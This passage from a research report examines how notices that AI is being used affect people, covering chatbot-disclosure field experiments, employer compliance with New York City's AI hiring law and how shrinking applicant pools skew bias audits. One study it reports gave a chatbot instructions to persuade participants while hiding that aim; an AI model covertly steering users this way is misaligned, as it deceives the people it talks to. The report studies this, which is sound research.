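None of these experiments measured that change. The closest evidence comes from the caption-writing task described earlier. People pasted in more text for ChatGPT than for a human, but doing so did not earn them higher marks.

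An example with invented figures shows how much a notice might affect the gap between two groups. Suppose a screening model accepts 30% of applicants who polish their CVs with a language model and 20% of equally good applicants who don't. Without a notice, 60% of group A and 40% of group B polish their CVs this way. Group A's selection rate is then 26% and group B's is 24%, an impact ratio of 0.92. If a notice raises use to 80% in group A and 45% in group B, the rates become 28% and 24.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.88. Most of the gap between the groups existed before the notice. If the notice instead reached mainly people in group B who hadn't known that a language model would read their CVs, it would narrow the gap.

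The wording of the notice could also affect how much it helps applicants game the evaluation. If it mentions only "AI", an applicant can't tell whether a language model will judge her prose or a simpler program will look for a required licence. Polishing her summary would help only in the first case.

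## What happens when people learn they are talking to a chatbot?

A business can lose most of its sales by telling customers that they are talking to a machine, if they would otherwise have thought it was a person. The notice seems to make little difference to people who can already tell. The most widely cited field experiment, from 2019, used a voice that hardly anyone recognised as artificial, so it is a poor guide to chatbots that almost everyone recognises.

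With no score to game, a customer can respond to the notice only by leaving or by behaving differently.

### A bot that passed for human

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to scripted sales calls from a bot or a human. Leeuwis, summarizing the study in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, adds that they were customers of an online finance company in Asia who had nearly finished repaying a loan. The caller offered to renew the loan on special terms, available for 24 hours.

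Some customers got a call from one of the company's best or worst human callers. The rest got a call from the same bot, which either never identified itself or did so at one of three times: before the conversation, at the end of it, or after the customer had decided. The bot's voice, script and offer were the same in every call, so comparing those calls isolates the effect of disclosure. The calls in which the bot never identified itself also provide a baseline that most of the hiring experiments lack.

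The bot that never identified itself sold as well as the best workers and four times as well as the worst. When it identified itself before the conversation, its purchase rate fell by 79.7%. So for every 100 sales the undisclosed bot made, the disclosed one would have made about 20 from the same number of calls, and the worst workers about 25. The 79.7% is a relative fall, so it does not show how many customers in every hundred changed their decision. The purchase rate could have dropped from 20% to 4%, for example, or from 5% to 1%.

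Disclosing later reduced sales much less. According to Leeuwis, the bot sold almost as well as the best workers if it disclosed only after the customer had decided, when the notice could no longer affect the decision. It sold less if it disclosed at the end of the conversation. Neither time would be early enough for Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

### Did customers hang up or say no?

Many customers hung up when they learned they were talking to a bot, and those who stayed bought less often. Leeuwis reports that more than 56% hung up after the bot identified itself at the start. If all of them would have stayed on the line with an undisclosed bot and bought as often as everyone else, losing them would have cut every 100 sales to 44. Sales actually fell to about 20, so the customers who stayed must have bought less than half as often as they otherwise would have.

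Some people hang up on any sales call, so the notice probably caused fewer than 56% of customers to leave, and more of the lost sales came from people who stayed, though the exact split is uncertain. In a student reanalysis, *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*, Sisodiya (2025) reports similar hang-up rates across the groups but also describes early hang-ups after disclosure, without reconciling the two.

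Luo and colleagues found that the large fall in purchases persisted when they accounted for hang-ups. Calls were also substantially shorter after disclosure. Customers became curt and rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same bot. This is a fairly pure case of algorithm aversion, since the bot's performance gave them no reason to think less of it.

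### Why might people react differently now?

Leeuwis reports that 97% of customers did not realise they were talking to a machine. The probability they gave to AI when nobody mentioned it, *q*, was therefore close to zero, and nearly all of them learned something new from the notice. A customer who opens a chat window on a shop's website today probably expects a machine, so she would learn little from the same notice.

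People may also draw a different conclusion from the word "bot" now than in 2019, when it could reasonably suggest a rigid program that would not understand a question. The notice did less harm among customers who had already used AI, and many more people have used it since. But those customers had chosen to use AI and may have differed in other ways, such as age or education, so the comparison does not prove that experience itself reduces the harm.

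The calls were also unsolicited, and someone who dislikes automated sales calls may hang up even if the machine is very capable. Realistic voices could make notices more informative again. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that people are becoming less certain whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The effect of a notice may therefore have shrunk in text chats but stayed large on the telephone.

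### Making a disclosed bot sound more human

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller negative effect on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to calls from different versions of the platform's voice bot. Disclosure at the start of the call made drivers about 11% less likely to respond.

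The difference between the 80% and 11% penalties does not show that the penalty fell over time. Responding to a call about available work is a smaller step than renewing a loan, and drivers had a practical reason to listen. The journal's reference number also suggests the researchers submitted the paper in 2022, so the calls probably predate current voice agents.

The researchers also gave some versions the interjections and filler words people use while thinking. These raised the probability of a response by 5.6%, lengthened conversations by 24.9% and made drivers 10.1% more likely to say they would accept an order. The 11% loss comes mainly from lower participation, while the longer conversations suggest that drivers behaved differently once they had answered.

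Xu, Dai and Yan report that outcomes still improved when the bot disclosed its identity and used the human-like features. They conclude that such features may counteract the effect of disclosure. But when the two effects are estimated separately, the 5.6% gain from the features makes up only about half of the 11% loss from disclosure. The drivers may have trusted the more natural voice more, as the researchers propose, or found it easier to talk to.

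### Telling people that humans are listening too

Many "chatbots" are partly human, with employees answering whatever the software cannot. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a company tells customers this, using a field experiment at a telecommunications company in February 2019. The company's chat assistant introduced itself to all 8,966 customers as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", so everyone got an interaction notice. The researchers varied only whether customers also learned that employees were involved.

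The company told some customers at the start that an employee would read their message if the chatbot, Lisa, could not answer. It told others only when an employee stepped in, others at both points, and others not at all. Employees stepped in whenever the chatbot needed help, whether or not the company had told the customer.

| When customers learned about the humans | Customers | Words per message | Employee replies per chat |
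|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,179 | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| At the start | 2,326 | 8.8 | 1.03 |
| When an employee stepped in | 2,110 | 7.2 | 1.02 |
| At both points | 2,351 | 8.9 | 1.26 |

Customers who learned about the humans at the start wrote 23% more words per message and used fuller sentences. They were also more likely to ask for an employee, although only 3.3% of all chats contained such a request. The researchers found no difference in how well the chats resolved customers' problems, so the longer messages probably reflect a change in how customers behaved rather than some customers giving up early.

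A second experiment helps explain the change. Gnewuch and colleagues asked 288 people to contact a test version of the service about a surprisingly high phone bill. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern about making a good impression averaged 2.7 when they read nothing about humans and 3.7 when they read at the start that a human might answer. People apparently worded their messages more carefully when they thought a person might read them.

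The researchers argue that longer, more natural messages confused the software, which created more work for employees. This does not fully explain the field results. When customers did not learn about the humans until an employee stepped in, employee replies rose by 38%, but customers' messages were hardly any longer. Some customers may have kept the conversation going because they knew a person was there. The software also had to match each message to a fixed list of requests, so a language model that can handle full sentences might not create the same extra work.

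### Cooperation with a declared bot

A sales call lasts a few minutes, so it can't show whether people would warm to a machine as they got to know it. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose each round whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain at the other's expense by defecting.

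The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds with either a human or a bot. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, saying that a bot was human or a human was a bot. This let them separate the effect of believing a partner is a bot from the effect of actually playing with one.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, averaged across whether the partner was labelled a bot or a human. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which cancelled out the bot's advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round. The gap appeared in the second round, even among people whose partners had made the same choices, and lasted for the rest of the game.

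The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to be better off if they treat the bot like a human, but these people cooperated no more than those who had learned only that it was a bot.

Part of the lasting gap may come from the bot, which adjusted its strategy to the payoffs it received and became less likely to seek mutual cooperation when people defected. A label can therefore change how an adaptive system behaves as well as how people treat it. Everyone received a label, true or false, so the experiment has no unlabeled group for comparison.

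### Has the penalty shrunk?

Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot now appears to barely reduce how much it persuades them in a text chat. In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that was built on GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for one side. A third of the participants saw no notice, and another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat.

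On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The label also did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but at least 98% of those who did not see it also said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Here *q* was close to one, nearly the opposite of the 2019 sales calls. The subject of the conversation may also matter. The researchers cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that an AI was about as persuasive when people believed it was human as when they did not. If people judge an argument mainly on its content, a label would do little even if it surprised them.

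The remaining participants saw the same label and also learned the chatbot's purpose, including its instructions to persuade them and hide that aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early does not explain the weaker effect. However, everyone had to exchange at least two messages, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their experiment cannot show who would have refused to start.

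Many people still hang up when an AI interviewer calls them. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, used a language-model interviewer to call 104 members of an American survey panel. During the introduction, it told them that it was an AI and that they could end the call. In the April 2025 round, 70 people picked up, 29 of them hung up during the introduction and 30 finished the survey.

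The researchers had no comparison group that heard a human or an undisclosed AI, so we can't tell how much the notice contributed to the 41% who hung up. A month earlier, with the same notice, 58% had hung up. In between, the researchers had fixed the stuttering and long silences, but they had also moved the calls from a weekend to weekdays. Among people who got past the introduction, the share who finished rose from 32% to 73%, partly because some of them got a shorter survey. How well the AI works may therefore matter at least as much as the notice. What people want from the call may matter as much too, since only about 5% of the job applicants in the Philippine experiment refused to talk to the AI.

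Most other recent field experiments with language models vary something other than the notice:

- *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) tests a relational persona on the chat platform Agnes AI.
- *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) varies the tone of a travel planner used by 282 people, who wrote longer messages when it was enthusiastic.
- *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) measures what adding AI does to sales at a large online retailer.

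These experiments can show whether AI is useful or appealing, but not what happens when a company discloses that it is using AI. No one will know how much disclosure hurts sales calls today until someone repeats the 2019 sales experiment with a current voice agent.

### Do people tell a machine more?

Some people are more open with a machine because they expect it to judge them less. Leybzon and colleagues note that survey researchers have long found less biased answers to sensitive questions when no human interviewer is involved. In a study across 11 European countries, people who evaluated scripted debt-collection calls felt less judged by an AI voice than by a human one, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*.

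Feeling less judged can also make it easier to refuse. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to an AI caller for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. In the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human. But the AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also less likely to keep it than those who made one to a human.

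So the borrowers stayed on the line but behaved differently. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less uncomfortable about breaking it. But the AI followed a fairly rigid script and may have been less persuasive than a human caller. Its voice was easy to recognise as artificial, so telling borrowers it was an AI would probably have made little difference. The experiment compares an AI with a human, so it cannot isolate the effect of disclosure.

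The same problem affects most of the evidence on candour. An interaction notice can make people more open only if they would otherwise have thought a person was listening. In the experiment with Lisa, which comes closest to testing this, people worried more about the impression they made when they learned that a human might read their messages. But Gnewuch and colleagues measured how people wrote, not whether they revealed more.

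Sounding less human does not always encourage people to share. The truck drivers gave more information to the bot with human-like speech. But details of a delivery are not embarrassing, so trust may matter more than freedom from judgement when sharing them. *Disclosure By Design* raises the concern that people who do not know they are talking to an AI may unwittingly share sensitive information. A notice could make them less candid, which might be in their interest.

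### Do some groups react more strongly?

Little research has measured whether chatbot notices affect some groups more than others, and none of the published results discussed here reliably estimates such a difference by age, gender or language. If a notice made older customers hang up more often than younger ones, for example, fewer of them would hear about a cheaper loan, even if the bot treated everyone who stayed on the line the same way.

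Researchers could use existing data to test whether disclosure affected men and women differently. The dataset that Sisodiya describes records the gender, age and education of customers in the 2019 sales experiment. Most of the customers were young, so researchers could learn less from it about older people.

Gnewuch and colleagues recorded age and gender in their online experiment but used them only as control variables. On average across all versions of the chat, women and older participants wrote in a somewhat more human-oriented style, with longer and fuller messages. These averages do not show whether learning that humans were involved changed their writing more than it changed other people's.

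Choi and colleagues found that the AI caller's long-run disadvantage was largest among borrowers with low credit scores, who probably needed more persuasion to pay. These borrowers were responding to the AI, not to a disclosure notice, and credit scores are a poor proxy for age, gender or ethnicity.

Language could affect how people react to the notice. Someone with a strong accent may expect a machine to misunderstand her and hang up as soon as it identifies itself. Another person might prefer a machine because she can ask it to repeat a sentence without embarrassment. Leybzon and colleagues surveyed people only in English, and their AI interviewer handled some accented speech that human reviewers found difficult. An experiment that varied the notice among both native and non-native speakers could show which reaction is more common.

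## Do the notices required by law have these effects, and does their wording matter?

Notices required by law have probably changed applicants' behaviour less than the experiments suggest. Few employers visibly give these notices, applicants can easily miss them, and many applicants already suspect they will be assessed by software. Wording also matters. In online experiments, telling people that a human would make the final decision roughly halved their shift towards describing themselves as analytical, and getting them to question their beliefs about AI removed the shift.

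### Do employers give the notices?

The best evidence comes from New York City. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for notices as a jobseeker would, about four months after the city began enforcing Local Law 144. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, they found 13 notices and 18 bias audit reports. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice.

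The other 96% of employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool qualifies, so two firms can use the same software and decide differently. Employers may also send the notice directly to applicants, in which case the students would have missed it because they did not apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to give one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

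One company said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. If other companies do the same, the law changes whether AI assesses applicants as well as what applicants read. A rise or fall in applications could then come from the absence of AI rather than from a notice.

Even the posted notices were hard to find. Students clicked through 17 pages on average and often ran out of time. Employers had put the notices in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among other legal statements. In several cases, students mistook a company's statement that it did not use such tools for a notice. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University students, so the results may not apply to shop or warehouse jobs.

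Later counts cover audits, not notices, but they also suggest that few employers accept that the law applies to them. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that 25 companies had posted audits and two had later removed theirs. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 audit reports by early November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, though not all of that software uses AI or falls under the law.

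Counts of posted audits may understate how many applicants get a notice. Publishing an unfavourable audit gives potential litigants evidence against the employer, and auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A notice carries less of this risk, although giving one without posting an audit draws attention to the missing audit.

### Who checks?

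The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waits for complaints. It told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received none. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the number of complaints was still not significant. She added that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because an applicant who never sees a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

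Those who did try to complain might not have succeeded. The New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

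The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more capacity to act on them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More employers may therefore give notices in 2027 than in 2023, when the students searched.

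### Could anyone measure the law's effect on applications?

None of these New York studies counted applications before and after the law took effect, and such a count would probably have missed any change. In the recorded-interview experiment, about 7% fewer applicants finished when told that AI would evaluate them. If 4% of employers gave a notice and each lost 7% of its applicants, applications across the city would fall by about 0.3%, too little to stand out from ordinary monthly changes in the job market.

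A better study would follow employers that began giving notices on a known date and compare their vacancies in the city with similar vacancies elsewhere. Researchers would need each employer's application records and the exact wording and timing of its notice. This would be difficult in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues found no public register even of the audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but its title does not mention applicants. Colorado offers another opportunity because its duty will start for all covered employers on the same day, and researchers have until the end of December 2026 to record a baseline there.

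### What do applicants assume when nobody tells them?

Many applicants already suspect that an algorithm will assess them. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken game-based tests made by Equalture, a recruitment software company. The company had not told them who or what would assess their results. Applicants rated what they expected on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), and the average answer was 4.69, with a median of 5.

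If we treat each answer as a probability, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, the average implies a *q* of about 60%. A notice would then produce only the remaining 40% of the effect measured in an experiment that compares an AI evaluator with a human one, so the 3-point drop in completed interviews would shrink to about 1.2 points.

This conversion is rough because the applicants rated how far an algorithm made the assessment, not how likely it was that one was involved. People who have just played games on a screen also have more reason to suspect software than someone who emails a CV to a small firm. But suspicion has probably grown since the survey. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite industry surveys in which the share of American organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

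The answers also varied widely around the average. The published test result implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a good number of applicants leaned towards a human. These applicants would learn the most from a notice. If they were mainly older, for example, a notice would change older people's behaviour more than younger people's, even if both groups felt the same about AI.

Applicants who suspected more algorithmic involvement said they had adjusted their behaviour more. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.12, and the data were self-reported. But it suggests that some applicants adapt to AI before any employer discloses it, and a notice cannot have caused that part of their behaviour.

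The effect of a legal notice therefore depends on how many applicants get it, how many of them read it and how much it surprises them. Let *g* be the share who get it and *r* the share of those who read it. As a rough guide, the law produces

*g* × *r* × (1 − *q*)

of the effect measured in an experiment that compares an AI with a human. Suppose that 30% of applicants get a notice, half of them read it and *q* is 60%. The law then produces 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, of the experimental effect, which would turn a 3-point drop into one of about 0.2 points. Perfect compliance and attention would raise it to the 1.2 points calculated above. The figures for *g* and *r* are invented, but they show why an experiment with a prominent notice is a poor forecast of what a link at the bottom of a careers page will do.

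### What changes when every employer gives notice?

Applicants in most of the hiring experiments could avoid the notice by applying elsewhere, but a law that everyone obeys leaves them fewer places to do so. In the earlier example, a notice cut an applicant's estimated chance of getting the job from 5% to 4%. This lowered the value of applying to 250 euros, so she chose an alternative worth 300. Suppose the alternative is to apply for a similar job, also worth 10,000 euros to her and costing 150 to apply for, where she puts her chance at 4.5%. If a law requires the same notice there and her estimate also falls by a fifth, to 3.6%, that application is worth only 210 euros, so she applies for the first job instead.

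But if her alternative is to stay in her present job, she still drops out, because the notice doesn't lower the value of that job. A universal notice may therefore deter people who already have work while hardly affecting people who need it. It could also partly offset its own effect, because the number of vacancies stays the same. If some people stop applying, the rest face fewer rivals and have better chances than they think.

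Full compliance would also change what applicants infer when they see no notice. Suppose again that an applicant puts her chance at 4% with an AI and 5% with a human, and that *q* is 60%. Without a law, her estimate is 4.4% at every employer. With a law that every employer follows, it falls to 4% where she sees a notice and rises to 5% where she does not. The notice lowers her estimate by 0.4 points, but the gap between the two kinds of employer is one point, the same as in an experiment. The law could therefore bring more applicants to employers that use no AI, even though it requires nothing of them.

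In New York, an applicant can infer almost nothing from the absence of a notice. Even perfect compliance would not completely change that, because an employer can use AI without giving notice if it gives more weight to another factor.

People's stated reluctance does not reliably predict what they would do. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. In their own survey, 1,919 American jobseekers rated their willingness to apply to such employers at 3.24 out of 5 on average, and the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply. Steady application numbers after a notice would therefore not show that applicants approve.

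### Can a notice correct what people believe about AI?

The shift towards analytical self-descriptions depends on a belief that AI rewards analysis. Goergen and colleagues tested whether challenging this belief would prevent the shift. They used the ranking task from Study 4, where a lower total means a more analytical self-description. The table gives the median totals from three experiments, each with a third group that read more than a bare notice.

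| What the third group read or did | People analysed | Human assessor | AI assessor | AI with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong (Study 5a) | 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrote why the algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition (Study 5b) | 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Read that a human would make the final decision (Study 6) | 2,330 | 20 | 18 | 19 |

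In Study 5a, people who questioned their own expectations described themselves much as they would to a human. In Study 5b, people were told outright that it was "a misjudgment" to think an algorithm could not process emotions. They then described themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor (p = 0.02).

Because the researchers assigned these exercises at random, the results are good evidence that beliefs about AI cause at least part of the shift. But the text in Study 5b may also have worked as a hint about what to emphasise, since someone who has just written down why the algorithm might value intuition has an obvious reason to rank intuition higher. In a separate test, the same exercise lowered people's belief that the assessor favours analysis only to about the level for a human (5.05 and 5.01 out of 7), so that belief alone does not explain why people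 emphasised intuition more than the human group did.

An employer could not easily copy either exercise. Applicants will not write a paragraph about their assumptions before they apply, and reading a sentence would probably have less effect. The claim in Study 5b would also mislead them unless the employer's tool took emotion and intuition into account.

A criteria notice reduced embellishment in the experiments described earlier and may be a more practical remedy. Goergen and colleagues expect Article 13 of the EU AI Act to give applicants this kind of information. But the article requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the organisations that use them, so applicants would receive the information only if the employer passed it on.

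### Does it help to say that the tool ignores gender?

Employers can also use a notice to reassure people. Yakov Bart, Lily Morse and Mike Teodorescu compared three descriptions of how a hiring algorithm avoids bias, according to Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*. One group read that the algorithm did not consider race, gender, age or other protected characteristics. Another read that it continually checked for disparities so that groups would have similar selection rates. A third read that equally qualified people would have the same chance of an interview whatever their gender.

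Only the "blind" algorithm clearly improved people's opinions. They saw it as fairer and said they were more motivated to apply. The effect came mainly from women and non-binary people and was not significant among men. But in the paid application task, hiding applicants' gender from the evaluator made no detectable difference.

Software described as "blind", meaning that it never sees an applicant's gender, can still favour men if it rewards things more common on men's CVs, such as an unbroken career. An employer could catch this by monitoring outcomes, but monitoring was one of the descriptions that did not persuade people. The wording that attracts the most women may therefore be a poor guide to how women will fare. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, which can differ greatly from whether they actually apply.

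Explaining how an algorithm works is different from telling people what it ignores. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) treats transparency and gender profiling as separate issues. A woman who learns exactly how a tool combines test scores may still worry that it counts her sex against her. If she is told only that it ignores her sex, she may not know what it rewards.

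Reassuring wording can also backfire. Wright and colleagues cite Leibbrandt and List's earlier finding that equal-opportunity statements can reduce applications from minority jobseekers. They also cite research that found such statements can persuade minority applicants to reveal information that recruiters then hold against them. An employer should therefore test a reassuring notice on real applicants before assuming it will attract them.

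### "A human makes the final decision"

Many employers say in their notices that a human makes the final decision. In Study 6, people who read that an AI would assess them in the first stages and a human would decide at the end described themselves as less analytical than those who expected only an AI, but more analytical than those who expected only a human (p = 0.01). This fits the results of the paid application task, where applications fell less when a person kept the final decision.

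Jobseekers care a great deal about who makes the hiring decision. Wang and colleagues showed each of their 1,919 participants eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems differed at random in six features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

| Change to the system | Increase in its chance of being chosen, in points |
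|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
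| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The two kinds of human involvement scored only 3 points apart, which suggests that most people do not distinguish much between them, although they protect applicants very differently. A person can see every application if the AI only makes suggestions, but an AI that screens first can reject applicants before anyone reads their applications. An employer can truthfully write "a human makes the final decision" in both cases. Also stating whether a person reads rejected applications would make the notice more informative, and possibly less reassuring.

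Wang and colleagues also asked whether people value these safeguards only as a way to correct mistakes. The value of the review after rejection, the human alternative and the bias audit changed by less than 5 points between a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people and one that wrongly rejects 30%. If people valued the review only for correcting mistakes, it should have mattered more at the higher error rate.

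This fits the idea that people value fair treatment for its own sake. But participants may instead have doubted that an error-prone employer would run a good appeal, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. They also chose between imaginary systems, could not reject both and paid nothing for any feature. The results therefore rank what jobseekers want but do not predict how many would apply.

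Several states are replacing bias audits with notices. The low value that people put on audits doesn't justify this change. An audit mainly benefits whole groups, including people who never read it, so someone choosing between two employers has little reason to give it much weight.

### Is a notice worth requiring even if nobody reacts to it?

Disclosure can be justified whether or not it changes how applicants behave. Applicants may be entitled to know that a machine is judging them, just as a defendant is entitled to know who the judge is. They also need this information to use their other rights. A deaf applicant, for example, cannot ask for an adjustment to a speech-scoring tool, or complain about it, if she does not know it is being used. On this view, the small effects found in hiring experiments count in favour of disclosure, because they mean that employers can be truthful without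 losing many applicants.

Critics can still object that a notice gives people little real choice. Wright and colleagues explain that Local Law 144 relies on applicants to avoid employers whose tools they distrust. But the city does not require employers to offer an alternative process, so someone who needs a job may have to accept the AI or not apply. Applicants also lack the information to choose well, because employers do not have to publish how biased their human recruiters are. Notices also take time to read. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that reading the equivalent notices about data privacy would take each person hundreds of hours a year.

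These objections support adding to the notice more than abolishing it. If applicants have a right to human review after a rejection, for example, they don't have to compare employers in advance, and only those rejected have to act. This right still depends on disclosure, since people must know that an AI was involved before they can request a review. It also depends on the reviewer, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people often defer to the automated recommendation they are supposed to check.

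## How does a changed applicant pool distort a bias audit, and can that be corrected?

A notice can change a bias audit's result without changing the AI, because the audit covers only the people who stay long enough for the AI to assess them. If strong applicants from one group leave, a fair tool can look biased, while the loss of weak applicants can hide a real bias. The effects of notices in the larger experiments were probably too small to move an audit's result by more than a few hundredths, which would matter mainly to an employer close to a legal threshold. Employers can correct some of the distortion, but most corrections require assuming how the people who left would have scored.

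### Whom does the audit count?

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the audit formula. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the department's sample audit, a tool passes 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.98 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

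The formula divides by the number of people who "applied", but a person becomes a candidate only by submitting everything the employer requires. The audit normally uses data that employers collected while using the tool to assess people. A woman who sends a CV but never records her interview after reading the AI notice does not appear in that data, because the tool has nothing to score. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes earlier steps, such as using software to search a CV database or invite people to apply.

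These exclusions can cover most of the people an employer invites. An audit of the recorded interviews described earlier would have left out about 60% of those invited, and an audit of micro1's AI interview about 75%. Most of these people would probably have dropped out regardless of what the notice said.

An employer's audit may describe other employers' applicants. A vendor can pool data from several clients, and any client can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule does not require the clients to be hiring for similar jobs or to have given similar notices. An employer with a prominent notice could therefore publish an audit based mostly on applicants who saw a vague notice or none.

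If a tool gives scores instead of passing or failing people, the auditor uses a scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed. This makes the result depend on the pool in a second way. When high-scoring women leave, the median falls, and more men score above it even though their own scores haven't changed.

### What counts as adverse impact?

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies use to enforce the law against job discrimination. These agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An impact ratio of exactly 0.8 therefore just meets the rule.

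Under the rule's exceptions, a larger gap may not count if it comes from small numbers, while a smaller gap may count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately" on grounds of race, sex or ethnicity. The last exception gives investigators a reason to look at people who never finished applying. But an earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) states that the guidelines do not treat recruitment practices as selection procedures, so it is unclear how far they would apply to a notice that discouraged people from applying, particularly one required by law.

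New York City uses the impact ratio but sets no pass mark. Its law requires no specific action after a poor audit result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

The federal rule may not last much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind them, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

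New York City wrote the formula into its own rules, so withdrawing the federal guidelines would not repeal it. But the city takes its race and sex categories from a federal workforce report, the EEO-1, which the EEOC (2026) has proposed to abolish. If that happens, the city may need to define the categories itself.

### Two different pools, one audit result

The web developer experiment shows how much an audit can miss. The AI notice raised women's completion rate from 51.6% to 69.4% and lowered men's from 60.4% to 47.7%. Suppose the same tool scores everyone who finishes, whatever the notice says, and passes half of the women and half of the men.

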